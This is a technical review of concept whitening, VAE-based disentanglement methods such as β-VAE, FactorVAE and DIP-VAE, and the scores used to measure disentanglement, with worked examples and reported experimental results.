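Axes at right angles can't both line up with related concepts, and the mismatch grows as the concepts become more alike. If the concepts' average activations are equally long and θ degrees apart, each of the best two axes misses its concept by (90 − θ)/2 degrees. At 45 degrees apart, each axis misses by 22.5 degrees, and an average picture of the second concept scores 41% as high on the first axis as an average picture of the first concept does. In the earlier example, airplanes and sky were 60 degrees apart, and the figure was about 27%.

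More concept steps wouldn't help, because a rotation keeps all angles the same. Only the whitening or the earlier layers can move the two averages further apart.

One picture can show two concepts even when their axes are at right angles. Chen and colleagues found that a picture of a person in bed scored high on both the "person" and the "bed" axis. An axis is harder to keep pure when its example pictures regularly contain something else, as airplane pictures contain sky. Zhou and Gerych address this by fitting all the concept labels at once in a regression, so that the direction for "airplane" represents what an airplane adds to a picture, given the other labelled concepts in it.

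Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this problem with 21 classes of farm images in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*. When they plotted the test images on the axes for Melrose and Fuji apples, plain concept whitening put nearly all of them in the corner meant for Melrose apples. Their version, HaST-CW, arranges concepts in a tree, and images of a parent concept, such as "apple", should also score well on the axes of its children. An extra loss pushes sibling concepts apart but keeps them closer to each other than to their cousins. Since a rotation doesn't change distances, this loss can work only by changing other parts of the network.

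HaST-CW separated the two kinds of apple better. Its accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 69.3% for plain whitening, a much smaller difference than the variation between runs.

Medical images raise a related problem, because one image often shows several concepts and no boxes mark where each one is. In *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Hou, Xu and Chen (2024) train a separate classifier on whole-image labels and use it to mark the region that seems to show each concept. The concept step then averages only the activations in that region.

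On 827 skin images, these masks raised the average AUC of the concept axes from 0.748 to 0.774. Random masks raised it to 0.759, so over 40% of the gain may have come from masking itself rather than from finding the right region. The AUC for diagnosis was 0.886, compared with 0.865 for plain whitening and 0.895 for an ordinary network. Hou and colleagues plan to relax the requirement that the axes of correlated concepts be at right angles.

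### Axes without labels

Most axes in a whitened layer have no named concept, and the network can use them for any mix of features. Barton and colleagues try to restrict this with Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening (MGCW), which groups axes into subspaces for broad concepts such as "beak". Within a subspace, some axes have a specific label, such as "hooked beak", and others have none.

The concept step maximises the sum of two terms. For pictures with a specific label, it uses the score on the labelled axis, as before. For pictures with only a broad label, it uses the highest score on any axis in the subspace:

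Σ (score on the labelled axis) + λ Σ (highest score in the subspace)

Each sum averages over a concept's example pictures, and λ sets the weight of the second term. A picture known only to show some kind of beak can align with whichever beak axis it already matches best, including a free one.

To test the free axes, Barton and colleagues labelled black, green, red and white napes (the back of a bird's neck) but gave pictures of blue napes only the broad label "nape colour". The free axis picked out birds with a consistent colouring that none of the labelled axes covered, which the researchers identified as blue napes. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a visual check of the eight highest-scoring pictures. The same display showed a flaw in the labelled "green nape" axis, because some of its top pictures had green leaves in the background instead of green napes.

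On the CUB bird dataset, with 36 specific concepts in nine broad groups, average purity was 0.822 for MGCW and 0.670 for plain concept whitening. Both were applied at the seventh of eight possible positions in ResNet18. On Places365, with everyday objects as concepts, the gap was smaller and largely disappeared at deeper layers. Barton and colleagues suggest that plain whitening can separate animals from food or sports equipment but has difficulty separating neighbouring parts of a bird.

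The size of the gain on birds is uncertain because a table in the same paper gives an average AUC of only 0.616 for what appears to be the same model and layer, and Barton and colleagues don't explain the difference. In that table, the AUC rises to 0.865 when each specific concept is compared only with others in its broad group. The axes may therefore be more useful to someone who already knows that a picture shows a beak and wants to know which kind.

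Adding MGCW usually reduced classification accuracy by less than two percentage points, and always by less than five. The size of the drop depended on the layer, and the deepest layer wasn't always the best choice.

MGCW also had purer axes than a concept bottleneck model on the bird data, with an average AUC of 0.82 against 0.77. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found bottleneck models purest, but they used a different measure. Their impurity scores test whether a trained network can extract other concepts too, while the AUC only tests whether one number ranks a concept's own pictures first. Barton and colleagues did not report a test like the impurity scores for MGCW.

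MGCW leaves many axes unexplained. The main experiments seem to use one free axis per broad concept, which makes 45 axes in the larger bird model, but deep layers of ResNet18 have hundreds.

### Would nonsense concepts also look separate?

Chen and colleagues also supported their method by showing that different concepts lie at nearly right angles to each other after whitening. A dispute about language models is a reason to be careful with this kind of evidence.

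*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, whitened the vectors that the Gemma model uses to score possible next words. It reported a distinctive geometric pattern among related concepts. For example, the vector for "animal" was at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal".

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis with meaningless groups of words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These groups were also nearly orthogonal, as were "joy" and "sadness", which one might expect to point in opposite directions. Random vectors from an untrained model gave the same result.

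This has a simple mathematical explanation. Whitening can make independent vectors exactly orthogonal if there are no more of them than the space has dimensions. Language models have far more words than dimensions, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal. In n dimensions, their cosine similarity averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions.

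One of the original paper's authors replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a shorter version of the criticism. The author calculated a similarity of 0.22 between "joy" and "sadness", so they are not quite orthogonal. The team had also added a test with groups of shuffled words, which produced the same right angles when the larger group contained the smaller one, but not when the team estimated the two vectors from separate data. The real concepts kept their right angles in both cases.

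A later test on mathematical concepts was less favourable. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) whitened the activations of two language models and computed the same kind of cosine for 120 pairs of a concept and a broader one. The predicted value was 0, but the actual values were −0.67 and −0.68, close to the −0.70 for unrelated concepts. Two vectors of equal length at right angles would give −0.71, so related concepts looked almost as separate as unrelated ones.

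Of the 2020 image results, the criticism most weakens Chen and colleagues' finding that pictures of different concepts had an average similarity of 0.05. Whitening centres the activations, so similarities tend to average near zero, and random groups of pictures might well have scored about as low.

Their ratio of 0.35 is harder to dismiss. Together with the 0.05, it implies that pictures of the same concept have an average similarity of about 0.14, whereas pictures in large random groups would be no more alike within a group than between groups. This objection doesn't apply to the purity scores either, because an axis aligned with a random group should have an AUC of about 0.5 on new pictures. Running concept whitening on random groups would check both points with little effort.

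### Beyond convolutional image models

In *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*, Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (2025) added concept whitening to a graph neural network, which represents a crystal as atoms and the connections between them. They know of only a few uses of concept whitening outside computer vision, such as one in drug discovery. The network classified crystals by which of three ways their layers stack, and the concepts were three angles between neighbouring atoms. With 33,520 crystal structures, accuracy was 84.94% with concept whitening and 85.58% with ordinary batch normalization.

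They then predicted magnetic ordering, using nine physical quantities as concepts, and reached 82.6% accuracy. Because these concepts are continuous, the researchers measured alignment by R², the share of a quantity's variation that the learned representation accounts for. R² was about 0.6 for electron counts and 0.4 to 0.5 for the strength of magnetic coupling, so the representation that a physicist would read did not capture about half of the variation in coupling.

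Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use whitening for a different purpose, in robots that play a team game of tag. Each robot's network predicts concepts, such as which opponent to chase, and some versions add unlabelled outputs for anything the concepts miss. Whitening discourages these extra outputs from duplicating the concepts. The researchers often whitened the outputs only partially because full whitening tended to make training unstable. Even full whitening would leave nonlinear dependence, so the unlabelled outputs could still carry information about the concepts.

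Barton and colleagues leave vision transformers and models that combine images with text to future work. Zhou and Gerych describe a related method, CEDAR, that rotates the latent space of a vision-language model and names each axis after the nearest text concept. Like the whitening in the language-model studies, CEDAR is used to analyze a model after training.

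## How do disentanglement objectives from beta-VAE onward work?

Unlike concept whitening, disentanglement methods look for meaningful axes in unlabelled data. Most change the training objective of a variational autoencoder so that each axis is more likely to capture a single factor of variation.

### The variational autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder compresses an image x into a short list of latent values z, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent axis, then draws the latent value at random:

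zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼε

Here ε is noise drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The resulting distribution of latent values for one image is the posterior, q(z|x). The model also has a prior, p(z), a fixed distribution that the latent values should roughly follow. The prior is usually the same bell curve on every axis, with the axes independent.

Training maximises the average over all images of

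E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction: it is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior and equals zero only when the two are the same. For bell curves it is

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

An axis with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to the KL term, but it contains only noise, so it gives the decoder no information about the image. An axis with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.1 identifies a value quite precisely and adds about 2.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The KL term therefore penalizes information, and its average is an upper limit on how much information about the image can pass through the latent space.

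### Raising the price of information

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced a one-number change to this objective in *β-VAE*:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

With β = 1, this is an ordinary VAE. A larger β increases the penalty on information in the latent code. Higgins and colleagues derive the formula from a constrained problem, in which the network has to rebuild the images as well as possible while keeping the KL term below a fixed limit. They expected a tight limit to force the network to find an efficient code, and an efficient code for independent factors to give each factor its own axis.

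To test this, they generated every combination of three shapes (heart, oval and square), 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. This gave 737,280 small black-and-white images, now known as the dSprites dataset. They trained a β-VAE with ten latent axes and β = 4 on them.

Researchers usually check what an axis encodes with a latent traversal. They encode one image, keep nine of the ten latent values fixed, and decode an image at each step as they move the remaining value from −3 to 3. In the β-VAE, one axis moved the shape horizontally, another moved it vertically and a third changed its size. Two others encoded rotation, roughly as a sine and a cosine. Their values repeated after a full turn for hearts, a half turn for ovals and a quarter turn for squares, which matches the symmetry of each shape. In an ordinary VAE, all but one of the axes mixed at least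 two factors.

### What a higher β costs

Higgins and colleagues found that a higher β often made reconstructions blurrier. The network could also lose whole factors, especially those that change only a few pixels. Disentanglement rose and then fell as β increased. If β is too low, the network has room to mix factors, and if it is too high, the latent space can't carry all the factors, so the network has to combine several of them.

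The right value of β varies widely between datasets. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for the shapes, 5 for pictures of chairs and 250 for photographs of celebrities. These values are hard to compare directly because the reconstruction term sums over pixels and the KL term sums over latent axes. Higgins and colleagues therefore normalize β by multiplying it by the number of axes and dividing by the number of input values. The normalized values still differ widely, at about 0.01 for the shapes, 0.04 for the chairs and 0.65 for the celebrities.

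Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* that the loss of detail is unavoidable. Let R be the reconstruction term and K the KL term of the best model at a given β. For β₁ < β₂, each model is at least as good as the other at its own β:

R₁ − β₁K₁ ≥ R₂ − β₁K₂

R₂ − β₂K₂ ≥ R₁ − β₂K₁

Adding the two lines gives (β₂ − β₁)(K₁ − K₂) ≥ 0, so K₂ can't be larger than K₁. The first line then implies that R₂ can't be larger than R₁. So raising β can never improve the reconstruction if training finds the best model each time.

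Sikka and colleagues also asked which β brings the encoder's posterior closest to the true distribution of the factors given the image. Independent factors often become dependent once someone sees the data. For example, if two independent numbers have an observed sum of 10, a high first number implies a low second one. A VAE encoder can't represent this dependence because it adds separate noise to each axis. A very high β also pushes the encoder's posterior closer to the prior, which ignores the image.

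In a linear model with two factors and 128 measurements, the encoder's error in inferring the factors was lowest at a finite β. A deeper network trained on random mixtures of ten handwritten digits gave the same result, averaged over 100 random starting points. When the decoder is fixed and only the encoder learns, the best value is exactly 1. These results don't show whether each factor has its own axis, so the best β for a readable traversal may be different.

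### Why might limited capacity separate the factors?

According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018), a heavy penalty on latent information makes the posteriors of different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes confuses one image with another. These mistakes increase reconstruction error least when the overlapping images look alike, so training tends to place similar images near each other in the latent space.

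They illustrated this with pictures of a blurry blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two latent axes, and a small step along either one moved the blob slightly. An ordinary VAE spread position over four axes, and at some points a small step made the blob jump or produced two blobs.

Burgess and colleagues suggest that each factor gets its own axis because the factors differ in how much they improve the reconstruction. If a shape is a few pixels out of place, almost every pixel along its edge is wrong, so position is worth encoding first. Other factors become worth encoding only when there is more capacity. Because the encoder sets a separate noise level for each axis, it can give two factors different precision only by putting them on different axes. Smoothness doesn't explain this separation, since a rotated set of axes would be just as smooth.

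"Understanding disentangling in β-VAE" tested the order in which factors are transmitted, using a simplified model that received the true factors of dSprites and learned how precisely to transmit each one. The total capacity was raised from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the model transmitted only position. Size followed at about 6 nats, and the reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. This supports the claim that factors become worth transmitting at different capacities. It doesn't show that a network would separate the factors itself, because the model received them already separated.

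Burgess and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, which later papers call AnnealedVAE:

E[log p(x|z)] − γ · |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

The large weight γ (1,000 in their experiments) keeps the KL term close to a target C. They raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, so that the network could learn one factor at a time and still have enough capacity for sharp images at the end. On a coloured version of dSprites, separate axes encoded position, size, shape, rotation and colour, and the reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

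### Why do the axes line up with anything?

The prior is the same in every direction, so it doesn't favor any set of axes. Rotating the latent space and undoing the rotation inside the decoder gives the same reconstructions. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves that this also leaves the ideal VAE objective unchanged. For faces, each rotated axis might mix head angle, skin brightness and hair length.

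They trace the preference for particular axes to the separate noise on each axis, which probably became standard because it simplifies the calculation. Suppose a decoder turns two latent values, a and b, into three pixel values:

4a + b, −3a + b, 5a − b

Noise in the latent values then causes an average squared error of 50σₐ² + 3σ_b², where 50 is 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 is 1² + 1² + 1². The KL term limits the total precision, which in this example fixes the product σₐσ_b. Transmitting a precisely and letting b be noisy gives the smallest error, 24.5 times that product.

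If the latent space is rotated by 45 degrees, the two new values affect the pixels about equally, and the error becomes 30.5σₐ² + 22.5σ_b². Even with the best noise levels, it is 52.4 times the product, more than double. The lowest figure over all rotations is about 23.2, which occurs when the two axes change the pixels in perpendicular directions.

Principal component analysis (PCA), a classical method for summarising data, also finds perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the variation each accounts for. Rolínek and colleagues show that a VAE does something similar around each image. Their proof assumes that every axis is either precise or filled with noise, which was close to true for at least 90% of training in all their tests.

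One test of this explanation removed the supposed cause by letting a β-VAE use correlated noise, so that rotating the latent space no longer changed the objective. On dSprites, each decoder was scored by how far its axes were from perpendicular, with zero being perfect. The average was 0.76 for the normal β-VAE, 1.08 for an ordinary VAE, 1.73 for the β-VAE with correlated noise and 1.86 for a random decoder. The version with correlated noise also disentangled the factors much less well. These results are strong evidence that uncorrelated noise matters.

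However, perpendicular directions don't have to be the true factors, and the argument only works when the factors affect the image by different amounts. Horizontal and vertical position affect dSprites images about equally, and Burgess and colleagues' model always gave them equal capacity, so two diagonal axes should work just as well. Yet Higgins and colleagues found that the position axes were horizontal and vertical, so something else must contribute, perhaps the square range of positions. Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem also rules out any guarantee that holds for all data.

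### Splitting the KL term

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) show in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* that the average KL term is the sum of three parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

Here q(z) is the distribution of latent values over the whole dataset, and q(zⱼ) is the distribution on one axis.

- I(x; z) is the mutual information between images and latent values, or how much the latent values reveal about which image the encoder received.
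- The middle term is the total correlation. Despite its name, it measures every kind of dependence between the axes, and it is zero only if they are independent.
- The last term, the per-axis divergence, measures how far the values on each axis are from the prior's bell curve.

For two Gaussian axes with a correlation of 0.8, the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51 nats. Total correlation also measures nonlinear dependence, which whitening does not remove.

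The split shows that the KL term measures more than information. In Burgess and colleagues' simplified model, the term reached 25 nats, but 13.5 nats are enough to identify any one of 737,280 images, so at least 11.5 nats must have come from the other two parts.

The main objectives differ in which parts they change.

| Method | Change to the VAE objective |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | Multiplies all three parts by β |
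| AnnealedVAE | Keeps the sum of the parts near a rising target |
| FactorVAE and β-TCVAE | Increase the penalty on total correlation only |
| DIP-VAE | Adds a penalty on the covariances of the latent values |

### Penalising only the dependence

In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) use a similar split of the KL term to explain β-VAE's blurry reconstructions. A high β penalises dependence between the latent axes, which should help disentanglement, but it also penalises the mutual information between inputs and latents, which is necessary for accurate reconstruction. Their method, FactorVAE, subtracts γ times the total correlation from the unmodified VAE objective.

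Computing the total correlation exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset at every step, so Kim and Mnih estimate it with a second network, the discriminator. They shuffle the values on each axis separately among the images in a batch, which keeps the distribution on each axis but destroys any dependence between axes. The discriminator learns to tell real latent lists from shuffled ones. If D is the probability it assigns to a list being real, the estimate is the average of ln(D / (1 − D)) over real lists. When the discriminator can't distinguish the two kinds, D is 0.5 and the estimate is zero. In tests the estimate was consistently too low, but the true total correlation still fell during training.

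β-TCVAE, the method that Chen, Li and colleagues propose, needs no discriminator. It estimates q(z) from the posteriors of the images in the current batch, with a correction for the size of the dataset. The estimate is biased, but it adds no settings to tune. The two methods have the same goal: the VAE objective already penalises total correlation once, so FactorVAE with weight γ corresponds to β-TCVAE with β = 1 + γ. Chen, Li and colleagues also tried removing the penalty on mutual information altogether. This made no significant difference, which suggests that the weight on total correlation matters most.

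Kim and Mnih compared the best settings of FactorVAE and β-VAE on dSprites at about the same reconstruction error. On their own disentanglement score, where 1 is perfect, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 and β-VAE about 0.73. On a dataset of coloured 3D scenes, the best scores were similar, but FactorVAE's reconstruction error was about 1.5% lower. Both methods had trouble with object shape on both datasets.

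An encoder can achieve a low total correlation by ignoring the image and outputting pure noise. Its axes are then perfectly independent but useless, because they carry no information about the image. Kim and Mnih therefore compare methods at the same reconstruction error.

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) use a simpler penalty in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*. Their method, DIP-VAE, subtracts

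λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Covᵢⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ (Covᵢᵢ − 1)²

from the VAE objective, where Cov is the covariance matrix of the latent values over the data. The penalty is zero when every axis has variance 1 and no two axes are correlated. DIP-VAE thus encourages what concept whitening enforces exactly, and it too misses nonlinear dependence.

DIP-VAE has two versions. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the values after noise is added. DIP-VAE-I keeps every axis in use, so it may split one factor over several axes if there are more axes than factors. Kumar and colleagues recommend DIP-VAE-II in that case.

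The difference between means and noisy values also matters for the other methods. Users normally read the means, but most of the penalties apply to the noisy values. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) report in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that raising β in β-VAE and β-TCVAE made the noisy values less correlated but the means substantially more correlated. A likely reason is that noise hides small, correlated changes in axes that the decoder barely uses.

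### The adversarial route

InfoGAN, which Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *InfoGAN*, is older than β-VAE and doesn't use an autoencoder. It extends the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. InfoGAN divides the random numbers into ordinary noise z and a few codes c. In the notation of *Where and What?* (2021), the generator G and a helper network Q minimise

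V(G, D) − β · I(c; G(c, z))

while the discriminator D maximises it. V is the usual GAN objective, and the second term is a reward for mutual information between the codes and the generated image. Q looks at an image and tries to predict the codes that produced it. If a code has no visible effect, Q can't recover it, so the generator earns the reward only by making the codes matter.

β-VAE penalises mutual information while InfoGAN rewards it, but InfoGAN's reward concerns generated images and only a few codes. The reward also doesn't require each code to control a single factor, since Q may be able to recover codes that each control a mixture.

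InfoGAN separated writing style from digit shape on MNIST, and pose from lighting in 3D renderings. On photographs of celebrities, it learned codes for hair style, glasses and emotion. But Kim and Mnih had little success with it on dSprites, even with a more stable form of GAN training. Their best model learned only size and tended to encode position in a code meant for shape. They acknowledge that they didn't search widely for a better architecture.

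### Beyond simple shapes

Researchers have tried these objectives on several kinds of images, usually at 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset | Images | Factors that some models separated |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 737,280 | Position, size, rotation |
| 3D Shapes (coloured scenes) | 480,000 | All six factors, in the best runs |
| 3D Faces (computer-generated) | 239,840 | Head angle, elevation, lighting |
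| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | 202,599 | Head angle, emotion, hair style, skin colour |
| 3D Chairs (computer-generated) | 86,366 | Viewing angle, width, leg style |

On the chairs dataset, Higgins and colleagues' model could combine factors in new ways, such as drawing an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination absent from the data. But the evidence is weaker on photographs than on shapes, because nobody has a complete list of the true factors behind a photograph. Kim and Mnih judged their CelebA results by looking at traversals, an approach they describe as subjective and a poor guide to a method's reliability.

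Realistic detail causes problems even when the factors are simple. Locatello and colleagues placed the dSprites shapes on random patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, and the reconstructions lost the shape, probably because the background covers far more pixels and so contributes more to the reconstruction term. On real photographs of a robotic arm, the reconstructions were blurry and the shapes of small objects were sometimes hard to make out.

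Discrete factors such as shape are also difficult, because a Gaussian latent variable has to represent the change from a heart to a square as a continuous movement. Kim and Mnih think this partly explains why their models failed to capture shape reliably. Quantized latents, which restrict each variable to a short list of values, suit discrete factors better, but a model of ordinary scenes also has to handle continuous factors such as position.

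Many factors in real data depend on each other, and a penalty on total correlation discourages a model from representing these dependencies. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) repeatedly splits total correlation into smaller parts. With four axes, for example, total correlation is the sum of the dependence within the pair z₁ and z₂, the dependence within the pair z₃ and z₄, and the mutual information between the two pairs. Penalising only the mutual information would let related factors, such as a person's height and weight, share a pair of correlated axes while keeping that pair independent of the other.

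## How is disentanglement scored, and do the scores agree?

Judging latent traversals by eye is subjective, so researchers also calculate scores that compare a model's latent axes with the true factors. Every standard score needs the true factor values for many images. Researchers who generate images with a program already have these values, which is the main reason synthetic datasets such as dSprites and 3D Shapes dominate the field. Recent work still relies on these datasets. For example, *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) tests a new method on 3D Shapes with two scores from 2018.

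### Three ways to compute a score

Intervention-based scores are based on which axes change least when one factor is held fixed. For the BetaVAE score, researchers choose a factor such as size and draw many pairs of images that share a size but differ in other ways. They average how far apart the two images are on each axis, which should be close to zero on an axis for size. A linear classifier then predicts from these averages which factor was fixed, and its accuracy is the score. The FactorVAE score uses only the axis that varies least while the factor is fixed, and measures how reliably that axis identifies the factor.

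Information-based scores start from the mutual information between each factor and each axis. The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two axes that share the most information with a factor. The modularity score takes one axis at a time and compares the factor that shares the most information with it to all the other factors.

Predictor-based scores use a model trained to predict the factors from the axes. SAP (separated attribute predictability) predicts a factor from one axis at a time and takes the gap between the prediction scores of the two best axes. DCI consists of three numbers. Disentanglement is high if each axis helps predict only one factor, completeness is high if each factor needs only one axis, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

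As Locatello and colleagues point out, the first two of these properties are different, and each score focuses on one of them.

| Score | Family | Property it aims to test |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE, FactorVAE | Intervention-based | Each axis captures at most one factor |
| Modularity | Information-based | Each axis captures at most one factor |
| DCI disentanglement | Predictor-based | Each axis captures at most one factor |
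| MIG | Information-based | Each factor is on only one axis |
| SAP | Predictor-based | Each factor is on only one axis |

### Two scores, two rankings

For K factors v₁ to v_K, the mutual information gap is

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(best axis; vₖ) − I(second-best axis; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

where H(vₖ) is the entropy of the factor, the amount of information needed to specify its value.

DCI disentanglement starts from a table of importances, in which Rᵢⱼ is how much axis j helps to predict factor i. Dividing each column by its total gives shares pᵢⱼ, and the score of axis j is

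Dⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ

The score for axis j, Dⱼ, is 1 if the axis matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is Σⱼ ρⱼDⱼ, where ρⱼ is axis j's share of the total importance in the table.

Suppose images vary in size and colour. These are independent, and each has two equally common values, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. The table gives the mutual information, in bits, for two invented representations with three axes each.

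| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation A, size | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Representation A, colour | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Representation B, size | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Representation B, colour | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

In A, the gap is 0.9 for size and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for colour, so MIG is 0.7. In B, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.9, so MIG is 0.5.

DCI usually takes its importances from a predictor such as a set of decision trees, but its formula also works on mutual information, and Locatello and colleagues tested that combination. In A, the shares for axis 1 are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives D₁ = 0.19. Axis 2 carries only colour, so D₂ = 1. Axis 1 has 60% of the total importance, so the overall score is 0.6 × 0.19 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.51. In B, no axis mixes the factors, so the score is 1.

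A therefore scores higher on MIG, and B scores higher on DCI. B is better for a reader who wants to know what an axis means, because each axis carries only one factor. Its weakness is that two axes carry size.

The same reversal occurs with trained networks. Locatello and colleagues show a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, both trained on 3D Shapes, whose traversals look about equally well disentangled. The FactorVAE scored higher on MIG (0.66 versus 0.33), but the DIP-VAE-I scored higher on DCI disentanglement (0.94 versus 0.77). This may be because DIP-VAE-I can split one factor over several axes, which lowers MIG but not DCI.

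### Fourteen thousand models

To find out what determines these scores, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets in their original study, and more than 14,000 on eight datasets in the extended version. They compared six methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. They trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength. The seeds fix the starting weights and other random choices in training. All models used the same architecture, with ten latent axes.

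On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, leaving 41% to the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a good seed often beat one with a good setting and a poor seed, and no method was consistently best. A paper that compares a few runs of a new method with a few of an old one could therefore easily report an improvement that is due to chance.

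Agreement between the scores depended on the dataset. On dSprites and two of its variants, all the original scores except modularity were strongly correlated, but on the other datasets the correlations were mild. The two closest pairs were BetaVAE with FactorVAE and, despite their different aims, MIG with DCI disentanglement. The extended study suggests that the second pair agreed because few of the trained models spread a factor over several axes without also mixing factors, which is the case where the two scores differ most.

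The scores disagree partly because they are computed from different tables. For one model trained on 3D Shapes, a table built with decision trees suggested that object colour and size were among the most entangled factors, while a table built with mutual information suggested viewing angle and wall colour. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formula, ideally applied to both tables.

The choice of score can change which model an engineer picks. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of settings on two datasets and ranked the models by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of scores ranked the models in roughly opposite order.

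### Choosing a model without labels

Someone using these methods on unlabelled data can't compute any of the scores and needs another way to recognise a good model. Locatello and colleagues checked whether reconstruction error, the KL term, the full VAE objective or total correlation could substitute for the scores. None of them was consistently related to the disentanglement scores.

They also tried choosing the best setting on a labelled dataset and using it elsewhere. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model when both were trained with a new seed.

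| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

The bottom right figure is barely better than chance. Settings transferred well only between dSprites and its coloured variant. Even with a good setting, the user could not tell good seeds from bad ones.

Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the images were enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven datasets. But the scores become less reliable with few labels. Two calculations of the same score ranked the models similarly with 10,000 labelled images, but much less similarly with 100.

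### Do higher scores mean fewer labels?

One argument for disentanglement is that a later model should need fewer labelled examples if each factor already has its own axis. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to predict the factors from the latent axes. They divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000, so a representation that needs few labels gets a ratio close to 1.

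Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with higher ratios. The clearest exception was 3D Shapes, where models with higher MIG or DCI scores did better with 100 examples when the classifier was a set of decision trees. On the dSprites datasets, higher scores went with higher accuracy, but perhaps only because the scores partly measure how much information the axes contain. Locatello and colleagues also caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so better models might still show a benefit. They cite other work that found benefits for fairness and visual reasoning puzzles.

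A classifier may not need factors to align with the axes. *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) proposes two scores for whether different factors occupy perpendicular directions, which need not be the axes. Across six datasets and three kinds of task, these scores correlated more strongly with performance than MIG or DCI did. This makes sense because a classifier can combine axes freely, though alignment still matters to a person reading one axis at a time.

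### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the correct disentanglement score for a trained network, so several researchers have constructed representations directly from the factors, for which they know the correct score in advance.

Carbonneau and colleagues gradually blended neighbouring factors until every axis was an even mixture of two. The BetaVAE score stayed perfect because its classifier could still identify each factor from a distinctive pair of axes. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) reports scores for a rotated representation, which keeps all the information but mixes the factors. The BetaVAE score was 0.96, MIG was 0.17 and DCI disentanglement was 0.40. The FactorVAE score was 0.34, about the same as for a random representation.

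The opposite mistake occurs when a factor needs more than one axis. An angle, for example, jumps from 360 degrees back to zero when encoded as a single number, but its sine and cosine change smoothly. Carbonneau and colleagues represented four angles by their sines and cosines. No axis mixed two angles, and DCI disentanglement based on decision trees was 1.0, but MIG was 0.0. MIG was also 0.0 when each factor had four identical copies, so it doesn't show how widely a factor is spread. DCI completeness does, falling from 0.7 with two copies to 0.4 with four. The original β-VAE encoded rotation roughly as a sine and a cosine, which would lower its MIG.

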